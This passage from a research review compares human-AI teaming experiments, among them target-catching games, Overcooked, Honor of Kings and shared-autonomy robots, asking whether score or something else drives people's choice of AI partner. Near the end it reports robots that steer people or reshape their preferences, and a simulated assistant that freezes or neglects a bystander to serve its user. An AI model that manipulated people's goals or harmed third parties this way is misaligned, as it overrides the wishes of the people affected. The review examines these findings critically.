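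If researchers give their own agent an advantage, this tends to raise both its score and its ratings, so the two measures appear to agree more closely than they would in an even contest. Comparisons between two rival agents are less prone to this problem because the researchers have little stake in which one wins. The two closest contests in these trials were both between rivals. In 2021, human-model play and population play served almost the same number of soups, but players clearly preferred one of them. In 2026, GOAT and GAMMA scored about the same, and players may have slightly preferred the one with the lower average score.

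## Experiments that change how the AI partner behaves

Most of the agents in the Hanabi and Overcooked trials differ in many ways at once. Experimenters can instead build several partners from one algorithm and change one known behaviour in each. If people clearly prefer one version, the likely reason is the changed behaviour or its effects during the game.

### Five versions of one planner

Mayer, Karny and colleagues used this design in *Human-AI Collaboration*. In their game, a person and an AI agent move around a circular arena and catch drifting targets. The person clicks on a target and the game calculates the route, so the skill is in choosing which target to chase. Targets are worth up to 15 points, and low-value ones are more common.

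When a player catches a target, a replacement appears only when the caught target would have left the arena, so every target the AI takes leaves one fewer for the person. Coloured markers show which target each player is chasing, and the screen displays each player's score and the team's total.

All five agents use the same planner, which considers every sequence of up to three catches and follows the most valuable one. It switches plans only when another is at least 20% better, because people in pilot studies found the agent too erratic when it switched more readily. The last two columns of the table show how often people chose each agent over the other agent they had played with.

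| Agent | Behaviour | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans as if the person were not there | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is chasing or will catch on the way | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stays out of the person's half of the arena | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but waits between catches for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
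| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Each of the 287 players played a three-minute round with each of two agents when the arena held at most five targets, and another with each when it held up to 15. The agents changed colour between the two pairs of rounds, so players had no reason to think they were meeting the same agents again. After each pair, players rated both agents on eight statements and chose the one they preferred to play with. This was only a stated preference, since the choice did not affect who they played with next and everyone received $5.

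### Choices and team scores

With few targets, teams that included Ignorant had the highest average score, and teams with Omit scored nearly as high. With many targets, Omit's teams did slightly better than Ignorant's, though the difference was inconclusive. People rarely chose Ignorant in either case.

Omit and Ignorant provide the cleanest comparison in the experiment because they differ only in whether the planner takes account of the person's targets. Among people who played with both, 82% chose Omit when there were few targets and 71% did when there were many. Omit collected fewer points than Ignorant, but its human partners collected more, so the team's total fell little or not at all.

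The two team scores were so close that preferring Omit meant giving up very few points. The other pairings with few targets are more informative because players often preferred the lower-scoring agent by a wide margin. Ignorant's teams averaged more points than those of Divide, Delay or Bottom-Feeder, yet 76%, 79% and 82% of players, respectively, preferred these agents to Ignorant. There were ten possible pairings, so each percentage comes from about 29 people. That is enough to take a split of 79 to 21 seriously, but a split of 57 to 43 could easily be chance.

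Many players complained that Ignorant was a poor teammate, even though they could see what it was doing and thought it was good at the game. One wrote that Omit, by comparison, "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate". Players gave all five agents similar ratings for "I understood the bot's intentions". With few targets, they also rated Ignorant as competent as Divide and Delay, but still preferred both of those agents to it. Players in the 2021 Hanabi experiment may have disliked Other-Play because they couldn't follow its moves or thought it played badly, but neither reason explains these results well.

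Players still cared whether their partner was useful. With many targets, people scored the most points themselves when they played with Bottom-Feeder, which left all the valuable targets to them. But 84% of those who had played with both preferred Omit, and players rated Bottom-Feeder the least competent of the five partners. When there are plenty of good targets, a partner that collects the least valuable ones contributes little. With few targets, when the person could collect nearly all the valuable ones, players were about evenly split between Bottom-Feeder and Omit (56% to 44%).

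### From choices to causes

To find out what drove these choices, Mayer and colleagues used a *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each option a utility, U, and assumes that the difference between two utilities determines how often people choose one over the other:

log(P(X chosen) / P(Y chosen)) = U(X) − U(Y)

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing X. If the utilities are equal, the log-odds are 0 and people choose each option half the time. People chose Omit over Ignorant 82% of the time, which gives odds of 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.56 to 1. The natural logarithm of that is about 1.52, so if Ignorant's utility is set at 0, Omit's is about 1.52.

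Because utilities add up in the model, the results of two pairings predict the result of a third. With few targets, 57% of players chose Omit over Divide (log-odds of 0.28) and 76% chose Divide over Ignorant (1.15). The sum is 1.43, which implies that 81% should choose Omit over Ignorant. The actual figure was 82%. The prediction is less accurate when calculated through Delay. People chose Omit over Delay 77% of the time and Delay over Ignorant 79% of the time, which implies 93% instead of 82%. With so few people in each pairing, an error of this size is not a serious problem for the model.

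The researchers then replaced each agent's utility with a weighted sum of things they had measured in the game:

U(X) = β₁ × (first measure for X) + β₂ × (second measure for X) + …

A positive weight β on a measure means that people tend to choose the agent with more of it. The measures were the person's score, the AI's score, the gap between the two, the number of *steals* (targets the person had marked first but the AI caught), and how often the players' paths crossed. For each measure, Mayer and colleagues calculated a *Bayes factor*, which expresses how much the data favour including the measure over leaving it out. They count a value above 10 as strong evidence for an effect and a value below 1/10 as strong evidence against one.

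| Measure | Bayes factor, few targets | Bayes factor, many targets | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals by the AI | 8,102 | 2.5 | Fewer preferred |
| Gap between the two scores | 7.1 | 272 | Smaller preferred |
| Person's score | 1.2 | 1.3 | Unclear |
| AI's score | 1.4 | 0.8 | Unclear |
| Crossed paths | 1.0 | 0.6 | Unclear |

Stolen targets mattered most when targets were scarce, while unequal scores mattered most when targets were plentiful. People minded being behind the AI more than being ahead of it.

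The researchers conclude that neither player's score drove people's preferences, but their results don't rule out such an effect. All four Bayes factors for the individual scores lie between 0.8 and 1.4, and a Bayes factor near 1 provides almost no evidence for or against an effect.

The score gap is also hard to separate from the scores themselves. Suppose a person scores 30 to the AI's 50 with one agent, and 35 to 45 with another. The second agent gives the person 5 more points and the AI 5 fewer, which narrows the gap by 10. Someone who chooses the second agent may have wanted more points for themselves, fewer for the AI or a fairer split. When the AI is ahead, the gap is the AI's score minus the person's, so the model can estimate these motives separately only if the data include rounds in which the person came out ahead.

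The choices between agents help check this result, because the researchers controlled how the agents behaved. They designed Delay to reduce the AI's lead by slowing it to the person's pace, and with few targets people scored more with it than with any other agent. Yet 77% of people chose Omit over Delay when targets were few, and 65% did when there were many, which would be unexpected if people mainly wanted equal contributions. People may dislike a partner that stands idle, or may mind an unequal score mainly when the AI got ahead by taking targets they were after. The screen showed both individual scores throughout, which probably made people more aware of the gap than they would be in Hanabi or Overcooked, where the team has a single score.

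### How well each kind of measure predicts choices

A model using all the game measures correctly predicted 62% of the choices not used to fit it, both with few targets and with many, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Always guessing the more popular agent in each pair, without any information about the round, would have been right about 70% of the time in either condition. That figure is slightly inflated because it uses the same choices to identify the favourites and to test the guess. Even so, it suggests that people responded to parts of the agents' behaviour that scores, steals and crossed paths did not capture well in a single round.

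The ratings were much more accurate, with 84% correct for few targets and 81% for many. With few targets, the best predictors were agreement that "the bot and I were a team" and that the bot's playing style was similar to the player's own. With many targets, the best predictor was whether the player found the bot fun to play with.

People gave these ratings moments before making their choice, and calling one bot more fun is close to saying they prefer it. The 84% therefore shows that people were consistent, but it is weaker evidence of what caused their preference than the steals are.

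A smaller experiment with 93 new players tested whether the questionnaire had shaped the choice by drawing attention to teamwork. Each player rated the agents before choosing in one half of the session and after choosing in the other. The order made almost no difference. Ratings predicted 78% of choices when they came first and 79% when they came second, while the game measures predicted 62% both times.

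The researchers also offered a $2 bonus to players whose team total was in the top half of their group, to see whether money would draw people towards the highest scorers. Omit's share of choices rose from 64% in the main experiment to 74%, and Divide's fell from 59% to 42%. Ignorant's share rose from 22% to 31%, but this change was too small to be evidence of a real difference. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the bonus moved people towards a partner that was both considerate and good for the score.

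That may be right, but the two experiments had different participants, recruited separately, so the bonus is not the only possible cause. The bonus was also a weak test of whether people would give up money for a considerate partner. Players chose after the rounds were over, and their choice did not determine a later partner, so they still lost no money by rejecting Ignorant.

### A partner whose habits people can set

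Omit defers to the person one target at a time. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, went further and let people choose in advance which jobs their Overcooked partner should favour.

Their training method, *behaviour shaping*, adds adjustable rewards to the game score. The team earns 1 point per dish, and the agent's reward is:

reward = dishes the team delivers + w₁ × dishes the agent delivers + w₂ × onions the agent puts in a pot + w₃ × dishes the agent fills with soup

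The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ change at random from one practice game to the next, and the agent receives them as part of its input. If w₁ is −1, the agent gets a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for delivering a dish itself but still gets 1 when its partner delivers one, so it learns to leave deliveries to its partner. If w₁ is +1, it gets 2 for each dish it delivers, so it learns to make deliveries itself. After training, anyone can change the agent's behavior by changing the weights, which players saw as settings called "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) and "Encourage" (+1).

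The changing weights also give the agent practice with many kinds of partner, because it trains with copies of itself that have different weights. McDonald and Gonzalez first tested whether this made it a better partner. They set all its weights to 0, hid the settings, and had 59 people compare it with an ordinary self-play agent. Each person played 45-second rounds in five kitchens.

In four of the kitchens, teams with the behaviour-shaping agent delivered significantly more dishes, and people preferred that agent. Neither result held in Forced Coordination, where one cook does all the potting, plating and delivering. Changing the rewards for those jobs therefore does not vary the behaviour of the other cook, whose role the person took. Preference followed the score in this experiment, as in most Overcooked trials with a clear winner.

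The main experiment had 116 players, who earned a bonus for every dish, and used the same trained agent throughout. Only the settings and what players knew about them varied:

- **Controllable:** the player chose the settings before each round, one for onions and one for plating and delivering.
- **Fixed:** the player could see the settings but not change them.
- **Hidden:** the player neither saw nor chose the settings.

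The fixed and hidden partners had random settings, except that they never discouraged both kinds of work. In each of two kitchens, players had three rounds with each type of partner and then chose one type for a tenth round. Unlike the choice in the target game, this one determined their last partner and could affect their pay.

After each of the first nine rounds, players rated how predictable, effective and enjoyable the partner had been on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much each rating rose, holding constant the other factors, including the kitchen and the settings.

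| Difference | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instead of hidden | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Controllable instead of hidden | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

When both partners had the same score, people enjoyed one whose behavior they could set more than one whose settings were hidden. The difference was modest, at about 7% of the rating scale, or roughly the effect of 1.1 extra dishes (1.39 / 1.23).

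The table also helps separate the effect of control from that of predictability. Seeing the settings made the partner seem much more predictable but did not clearly increase enjoyment. Choosing them raised enjoyment by a further 1.21 points, though the partner seemed little more predictable than before. If people simply liked knowing what their partner would do, they should have enjoyed the fixed partner nearly as much.

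Control also raised players' expectations. Players enjoyed both kinds of partner more when they thought it had followed its settings, but the link was stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves. Each extra point of agreement that the partner had followed its settings was associated with 0.57 more points of enjoyment for a fixed partner and 0.73 more for a controllable one.

Control can still have practical advantages when the score is held constant. Suppose two players have a partner that concentrates on onions. One chose this setting because they planned to deliver the soup, and the other got it at random and had to change plans. They may deliver the same number of dishes, but the first player probably has an easier round. Some of the extra enjoyment may come from having a partner that suits the player's plan. To separate this from the pleasure of deciding, McDonald and Gonzalez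 could ask people which setting they want, then give them that setting while telling them it was assigned at random.

The final choice of partner has a similar problem. After adjusting for scores, kitchens and settings, the researchers estimate that most people would choose the controllable partner in every kitchen. But a player who cares only about points, and not about having control, has good reason to choose it too. A controllable partner can be given the fixed partner's settings or better ones, so it should never be worse for a player who knows how to use them.

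People also vary in how much control they want. In the aircraft game in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), players could direct an AI agent by setting waypoints. Some never gave it a command in four rounds. Seven strongly preferred to direct it constantly, to the point of neglecting their own aircraft, and they often took heavy damage or even failed the round. Across all players, the level of control made no significant difference to the team's score. The seven may have enjoyed being in charge or believed the agent would do badly without them.

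### A taste for predictability or a mistaken belief

Players who chose the controllable partner for the last round of Overcooked did not always pick the highest-scoring settings. In three of the five kitchens (Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages), they tended to encourage one kind of work and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better on average. In Counter Circuit, they were split between two settings that both scored below the best. One encouraged onions and discouraged delivery, and the other encouraged both. In Forced Coordination, where the AI has to do all these jobs, nearly everyone encouraged both.

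McDonald and Gonzalez read the one-sided settings as some evidence that people value predictability over points. A partner rewarded for one job and penalised for another has fewer likely next actions. But in their own study, seeing a partner's settings led players to rate it as more predictable but not clearly more enjoyable, which makes this reading less convincing. A first check would be whether players rated partners with one-sided settings as more predictable than the others.

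A mistaken belief about the score would explain the choices just as well. "You do the onions and I'll deliver" sounds like an efficient plan, and players had little chance to discover otherwise. Before the last round in a kitchen, a player could have tried at most three of the nine combinations of settings with the controllable partner and seen one more with the fixed partner. One round is also a noisy measure of how good a setting is, and the setting with the best average over all players may not be the best for a player who is unusually quick or slow at one job.

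Telling people's goals from their mistakes is a problem in general. Economists deal with it in experiments on control by asking people what they believe before offering them the choice, then checking whether the choice fits the belief.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) had people look briefly at quiz questions and estimate their chance of answering their own correctly and a partner's chance of answering theirs. Each person then chose repeatedly whether a $20 payment should depend on their own answer or the partner's. If people had held accurate beliefs and cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves 50% of the time. Given their actual beliefs, they should have done so 56.3% of the time, but they did so 59.9% of the time. Overconfidence therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the excess, and the remaining third looks like a willingness to pay for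 control. The gap is wider in the version published in 2014, where people should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time given their beliefs but did so 64.9% of the time.

People showed a preference for control mostly when it cost them little in expected winnings. When the two estimated chances were within 10 percentage points of each other, people bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, 12 points more than their beliefs justified. When the chances were more than 20 points apart, they nearly always chose the bet they thought more likely to pay. Many of the Overcooked choices were between settings that scored about equally well, so even a slight preference for control could have decided them.

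People also give up money to make choices themselves instead of leaving them to a machine. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked 50 people to pick the better of two shapes or leave the choice to an algorithm. In half the task a correct pick earned £10, and in the other half a wrong pick lost £10. The screen showed the algorithm's success rate and its fee. The right answers were random, so people could only be right half the time, though on average they thought they were right 57% of the time. They would have earned most by delegating half their choices, but they delegated only 29%.

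After allowing for this slight overconfidence, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimate that people would give up £2.50 per choice to decide for themselves when they stood to gain, and £3.53 when they stood to lose. On average, people also judged fairly accurately how well they had delegated. This suggests they knew they were losing money, although they estimated their own accuracy only once, at the end.

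Experimenters often measure beliefs by having people choose between bets, but a taste for control can affect those choices too. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* gives the example of someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task, but would still rather bet on that than on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. An experimenter who infers beliefs from this bet will conclude that the person is overconfident. Owens and colleagues recognise the same problem in their own method and expect it to make their estimate of the taste for control too low.

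A version for Overcooked could avoid this by asking players to forecast how many dishes other people deliver with each setting, and paying them for accuracy. The researchers would then tell half the players the true averages and let everyone choose settings for several more rounds, paid by the dish. If players had wrongly believed that one-sided settings were best, those who saw the averages should choose them less often. But suppose a player learns that encouraging both jobs brings an average of seven dishes and a one-sided setting six, and still picks the one-sided setting. At 10 cents a dish, they are giving up 10 cents a round for something other than points, unless they think they are an exception to the average. Raising the pay per dish would show how much more they would give up.

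Players might discourage the partner from delivering soup because they enjoy doing it themselves, rather than because they want a predictable partner. The researchers could test this in a kitchen where the "onions only" and "deliveries only" settings score equally well and players rate them equally predictable. People who want a predictable partner should have no reason to favour either setting, while those who want a particular job should consistently choose the setting that leaves it to them.

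## Tests in which players want more than points

Many Overcooked players may like to deliver the soup themselves. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a trial in which people playing with a learned agent tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the agent, with no observable effect on the team's performance. This is weak evidence that the players wanted something besides points, because they gave up no points for it and the agent may have encouraged the habit. An agent that always heads for the onions leaves its partner little to do except deliver.

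Studies that observe or assign players' goals provide better evidence. Some researchers instead assume a range of goals and train an agent to handle them.

### Training with partners that have other goals

Yu and colleagues assumed the goals in their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play* (HSP). It starts from a list of events in Overcooked, such as picking up a tomato, putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup. A hidden reward is a weighted count of these events:

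Rw = w₁ × (times event 1 happens) + w₂ × (times event 2 happens) + …

The researchers draw each weight at random from two or three values. In their Distant Tomato kitchen, picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20 points, putting an onion in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10, and the normal points for a soup either count or don't. One draw might give 20 points for picking up a tomato, 10 for putting it in a pot and nothing for anything else. A partner with that reward would fetch tomatoes all game and leave the serving to its teammate.

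For each of 36 hidden rewards, the researchers train two players together in the hidden-utility game. From each pair, they keep only the player that pursues the hidden reward, called the *biased partner*.

Many of the 36 biased partners behave alike, because different weights can lead to the same play. To remove near-duplicates, the researchers count how often each event happens in each partner's games. They pick one partner at random, then keep adding the one that differs most from those already chosen, until they have 18. They then add 18 partners trained for points by the MEP method. These come from six agents, each saved at the beginning, middle and end of training.

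Without the filtering, the pool was bigger, but the final agent's average score with a model of a human player fell from about 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring and from about 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit.

In the last step, a new agent learns to maximise the game score while playing with partners drawn at random from the pool. It can't see their rewards, so it has to respond to what they do.

### How an agent spoils tomato soup

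The Distant Tomato kitchen has two orders, one for a soup of three onions and one for a soup of three tomatoes. A soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so when Yu and colleagues trained a fictitious co-play agent there, every partner in its pool learned to cook only onions, and so did the agent. When its partner put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless.

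The HSP agent was trained with partners that cook tomatoes. Once a pot contains a tomato, only adding more tomatoes makes a soup that earns points, so training for points is enough to teach the agent to follow its partner. Yu and colleagues tested this with a scripted player that did nothing but put tomatoes in pots. The HSP agent averaged 278 points with it, while three other agents averaged between 16 and 23.

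In this kitchen, the agent's training reward combined the score with a bonus for picking up a tomato when one was useful, a smaller bonus for placing it well, and a penalty for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The researchers usually reduce such extras to zero during training, but here they stopped at half. The agent was therefore rewarded for continuing a tomato soup but penalized for starting one. The rivals appear to have had the same extras, so the extras alone can't explain the gap. However, a rival whose partners never cooked tomatoes would have had little chance to earn the bonuses.

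HSP models goals other than the score but doesn't count meeting them as success. The hidden rewards shape the practice partners, but the final agent earns no reward for satisfying a partner's preferences. It helps with the tomatoes because adding onions would ruin the soup. A language agent described in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) treats preferences similarly. The agent is instructed to consider which jobs the human player prefers so that it can take the others and make the team more efficient.

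### Sixty players and four agents

Yu and colleagues tested HSP with 60 volunteers, over 90% of them new to Overcooked, and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with four agents for as long as they liked, then ranked the agents by how much each had helped. After the ranking, they played 24 games in which the researchers asked them to get the highest possible score.

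The researchers also slowed the agents down by adding seven idle steps before each move. In earlier trials, people had felt uncomfortable when an agent was so fast that the human player could add little to the score. Their discomfort is direct, though informal, evidence that players wanted something besides points, since a faster agent would presumably have scored more.

After free play, players ranked HSP first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP above it. With 12 people per kitchen, if one person swapped two agents in their ranking, the published preference figure would change by 17 percentage points, so small gaps mean little. The ranking question was also about help, which is close to partner preference but not quite the same.

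HSP also scored well. In Counter Circuit it averaged more than 155 points with people, about one soup more than the next-best agent. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, it averaged 383 points, while the next-best agent averaged 324. The other agents tended to ignore the middle pot even when the player tried to use it.

The Distant Tomato results show how the agents responded to people who used tomatoes. TrajDiv, listed in the table, is another method that trains agents with a varied pool of partners.

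| Average per game, when told to score high | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with people who preferred onions | 344 | 325 | 335 | 340 |
| Wrong ingredients added to a tomato pot | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes added to a tomato pot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The three rivals never added a tomato to a pot that already contained tomatoes. HSP usually added one, although it occasionally spoiled a soup, and it did almost as well as the rivals with people who cooked onions.

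Some players evidently still used tomatoes after the researchers asked them for a high score. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards tomatoes, but beginners might not have realised that onion soup was quicker. The researchers do not report asking anyone which soup they wanted to make or why, so the players' goals have to be inferred from what they cooked.

This hardly matters for judging the rivals. An agent that puts an onion in the tomato pot wastes the player's work if they love tomatoes, and loses them points if they are merely mistaken. This also limits what the trial shows about score and preference, because an agent that stops ruining soups should do better on both. The trial would reveal more if the agent could raise the score by working against the player's choice of soup.

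### What players of Honor of Kings asked for

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, began by asking 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings about their goals. In this game, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Each player could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, or add their own. A high MVP score, which rates an individual's performance, received the most votes, more than winning. The other three popular goals were taking part in more team fights, having more "highlights" (such as killing two or more opponents in quick succession) and collecting more resources.

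These goals came from what players said they wanted. The researchers then built the same four into the agent for everyone, so a player who had voted for only two got help with all four.

### Separating the agent's help from the player's own success

Adding the player's goals to the agent's reward gives the agent credit for staying near a good player, who achieves many of those goals without help. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the agent followed a simulated human player around for the whole game. Its teams won so rarely that the researchers left it out of the trial with people.

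Their own method, *reinforcement learning from human gain*, first estimates a baseline. The researchers take Wukong, an existing agent trained to win, and have it play many games with a program that imitates human players. From these games they learn how much goal reward the human player can expect from any given situation when Wukong is the teammate. They then train a new version of Wukong on the difference:

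gain = goal reward that follows the agent's action − goal reward expected with the original agent

Suppose a player can normally expect 3 units of goal reward from a fight. If the agent joins in and the player gets 5, the gain is 2. If the agent watches and the player gets the usual 3, the gain is 0, and the agent earns no credit.

Only positive gains count as help, and training compares each one with the average positive gain in that situation. If that average is 1.5, joining the fight is 0.5 above it, so the agent learns to do it more often. The agent also keeps its original reward for winning. Half of its practice games include no simulated human, to preserve its ability to win.

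### Better ratings and slightly fewer wins

In the trial, each person played 20 games with four AI teammates, sometimes the original Wukong and sometimes the new agent, without knowing which. Half the players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%.

| Average result | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, new agent | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
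| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players did better on all four goals with the new agent and rated it more than a point higher, but they won a little less often. No other trial described so far measures both the goals that players named themselves and, separately, the team's result.

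The win percentages are consistent with 150 games per agent in each group, which would mean 129 wins in 300 games with Wukong and 115 in 300 with the new agent. A drop of that size could easily be chance. But Gao and colleagues also found a slight drop over 10,000 simulated games per agent, so the new agent probably does win slightly less often.

Players received $5 per game and another $2 for a win, so they had a reason to care about winning. A fall of about five percentage points in win rate would have cost them roughly 10 cents a game. The ratings show that people liked the new agent better despite this small loss, but not how many wins they would have given up for a better MVP score, because they never had to choose between the agents.

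The instructions may also have widened the gap in ratings. Before playing, participants read that their goal was to win as often as possible and that their AI teammates would help with their individual goals. Wukong wasn't trained to help with individual goals, so it would have disappointed anyone who expected that help.

The four goals also may not explain the ratings. One player liked that the new agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do", while another complained that Wukong "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued". The second remark is as much about company and respect as about any statistic. Gao and colleagues could check this by matching votes to ratings. If players mainly valued progress towards their goals, those who voted for resources should have cared more about extra resources than those who didn't.

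### What counts as success when an agent steers

Steering a player is harder to judge than helping one, because the player may not welcome the change. In the trials by Hong and colleagues, the experimenters set the goal by changing the reward. Besides the tomato bonus, they tested a kitchen in which soups earned double if the human delivered them. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner and go to fetch ingredients. In one game, the player dropped an onion to pick up the plate and serve the soup.

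Success meant a higher reward in both cases, but reward alone does not distinguish between two tactics that could feel very different to the player. The plate is an offer that the player can ignore, and it invites them to do a job that people in the *CoGrid* trial seemed to like, while blocking the onions takes an option away. Hong and colleagues do not report asking their ten players what they wanted or how they felt about the agent, and do not state whether the players knew about the bonuses.

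*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) compared performance with people's opinions in an experiment where 51 people shared control of a robot with its software. One version of the robot always moved towards the goal the researchers considered best, and another helped people reach the goal they preferred. A third kept to the researchers' goal if the person seemed willing to adapt, and otherwise followed the person's preference.

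*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises results in which the robot that never gave way achieved the maximum performance "by definition", but people trusted it less. The version that sometimes gave way performed better than the one that always did, because many people adapted to it, and people trusted it about as much. So people may accept steering from a partner that stops when they resist. But their trust doesn't show that they got what they wanted, since some of those who adapted may have been persuaded while others may have just stopped resisting.

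Later work has moved further from measuring what people want. The driving study in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) counted a robot as successful if it could keep influencing people over repeated encounters. Participants rated how predictable the robot was and whether they had changed their own behaviour in response. The researchers took lower predictability ratings as a sign that the robot could maintain its influence. Neither rating measured whether participants welcomed the change in their behaviour.

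Asking players afterwards what they wanted might not reveal their original goal either. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) studies simulated people whose preferences can shift as they work with a robot. The robot aims only to complete its task with little assistance, but it can change what people want when it plans around how they learn. People who say they are satisfied at the end would then be satisfied partly because the robot changed their preferences. Experimenters who want to know a player's original goal should ask before the first game.

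An agent can also steer people to learn from them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot chooses actions that lead a person into situations where their next move reveals their goal. In a kitchen, an agent might clear the paths to both crates so that the player's choice no longer depends on which is closer. That would be more useful than blocking one path, provided the agent then helped with whatever the player chose.

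Some evidence suggests that people trust a robot more when it adopts their aims. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), a robot estimated each person's reward function. Trust and agreement with the robot's recommendations were highest when it used this estimate as its own objective, rather than only to predict what people would do. However, the study had only 12 participants, and the higher agreement is unsurprising because the robot was recommending what people already wanted to do.

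### Reporting success and fit separately

Several recent studies outside the usual Overcooked trials measure task results separately from how well the AI suited the person. In *Moving Out* (2025), a person and an agent carry objects together. The researchers measured task completion and also asked players whether the agent followed their lead, whether it understood their intention and whether they would like to work with it again. Because the researchers set the task, these answers show how well the agent fitted the player's plan for reaching an assigned goal.

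Alongside their Hanabi trial, Attig and colleagues created a sharper contrast by assigning 182 people the goal of correcting factual errors in encyclopedia articles. The study used four versions of a chatbot. One only helped with the corrections, and another also supplied sources. A third helped with the corrections but also simplified the text, which conflicted with the user's goal. The fourth did not support the goal at all.

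Because everyone had the same known goal, the researchers could tell unwanted help from failure. They could not have done this by counting corrected errors, since the version that simplified the text might correct just as many as the others. An Overcooked trial could use a similar design by asking half the players to make tomato soup and measuring both the score and the number of tomato soups. This would show whether an agent can help with a goal other than the score, but not how many people have such goals when nobody assigns them.

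People may also care about effort, which a result can hide. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) compares the quality of joint human-AI work with the effort the interaction required from the user, across four tasks. Work with identical quality ratings could require very different amounts of effort, and users' subjective ratings did not reliably reflect the difference. A questionnaire can therefore miss some of the effort, just as a score can.

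Other separate measures have less to do with players' own goals. *ConflictBench* (2026) separately reports how often an AI reaches an outcome that is good for humans and how often it shows an intention to put human interests first. Having both scores helps distinguish bad planning from bad aims. But the designers decide which outcomes are good, and a language model judges the intentions, so the results don't reflect any actual person's wishes. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) argues more generally that closer alignment between people and AI does not always lead to better results. It is a position paper, so it gives a reason to measure alignment and results separately but offers no new measurements.

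### When helping one player costs another

Helping players with their own goals could harm their teammates. A player who chases highlights may abandon a defence or take a kill that someone else had set up. The Honor of Kings trial could not show much of this because each team had one human and four agents, so the only visible harm to the team was the possible drop in wins.

Records from League of Legends, a similar game, seem at first to support the worry. Caldeira, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Intelligence Outperforms Individual Talent*, analysed 31,055 ranked matches between human teams. The teams they classed as cooperative won about 90% of their games, and non-cooperative teams won 20%.

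Players who mainly acquired resources for themselves won 72% of the time, compared with 53% for those who mainly shared. The most successful teams were cooperative ones in which most players were acquirers, and they won 94% of their games. This suggests that gathering gold and experience for oneself is not usually bad for the team.

Neither finding is much evidence of cause. The statistical factors behind the team labels depend heavily on average gold and experience, and a team earns more of both when it is winning. Assists are also affected by who is winning, because a losing team has fewer successes to assist with. The labels also describe what players did, so a player who collects a lot of gold may want glory or may have a role that needs the gold. Caldeira and colleagues show that acquiring resources is compatible with good teamwork, but they don't show what happens when someone puts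 personal glory first.

A more direct test comes from simulated agents. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed three of them on a small grid: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with goals of its own. They measured the bystander's *empowerment*, which is how much its moves affect what happens next:

E = I(the bystander's next three moves; the state of the grid after them)

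Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the bystander has four equally likely choices that lead to four different results, its empowerment is log 4, or about 1.39. If an obstacle makes all four choices lead to the same result, the empowerment is 0.

The researchers generated 400 layouts and tested two types of assistant. One tried to increase the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The researchers counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with these assistants than with one that acted at random.

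| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that helped with a specific goal did the most harm once it could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant could also do harm through neglect. In some layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not help the user.

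These rates measure how many layouts were affected, not how serious the loss was. The bystander also never adapted or complained. The setting differs from a cooperative game, where both players share the score. An agent that freezes a useful teammate in Overcooked will usually deliver fewer soups, so a reward that includes the score gives the teammate some protection.

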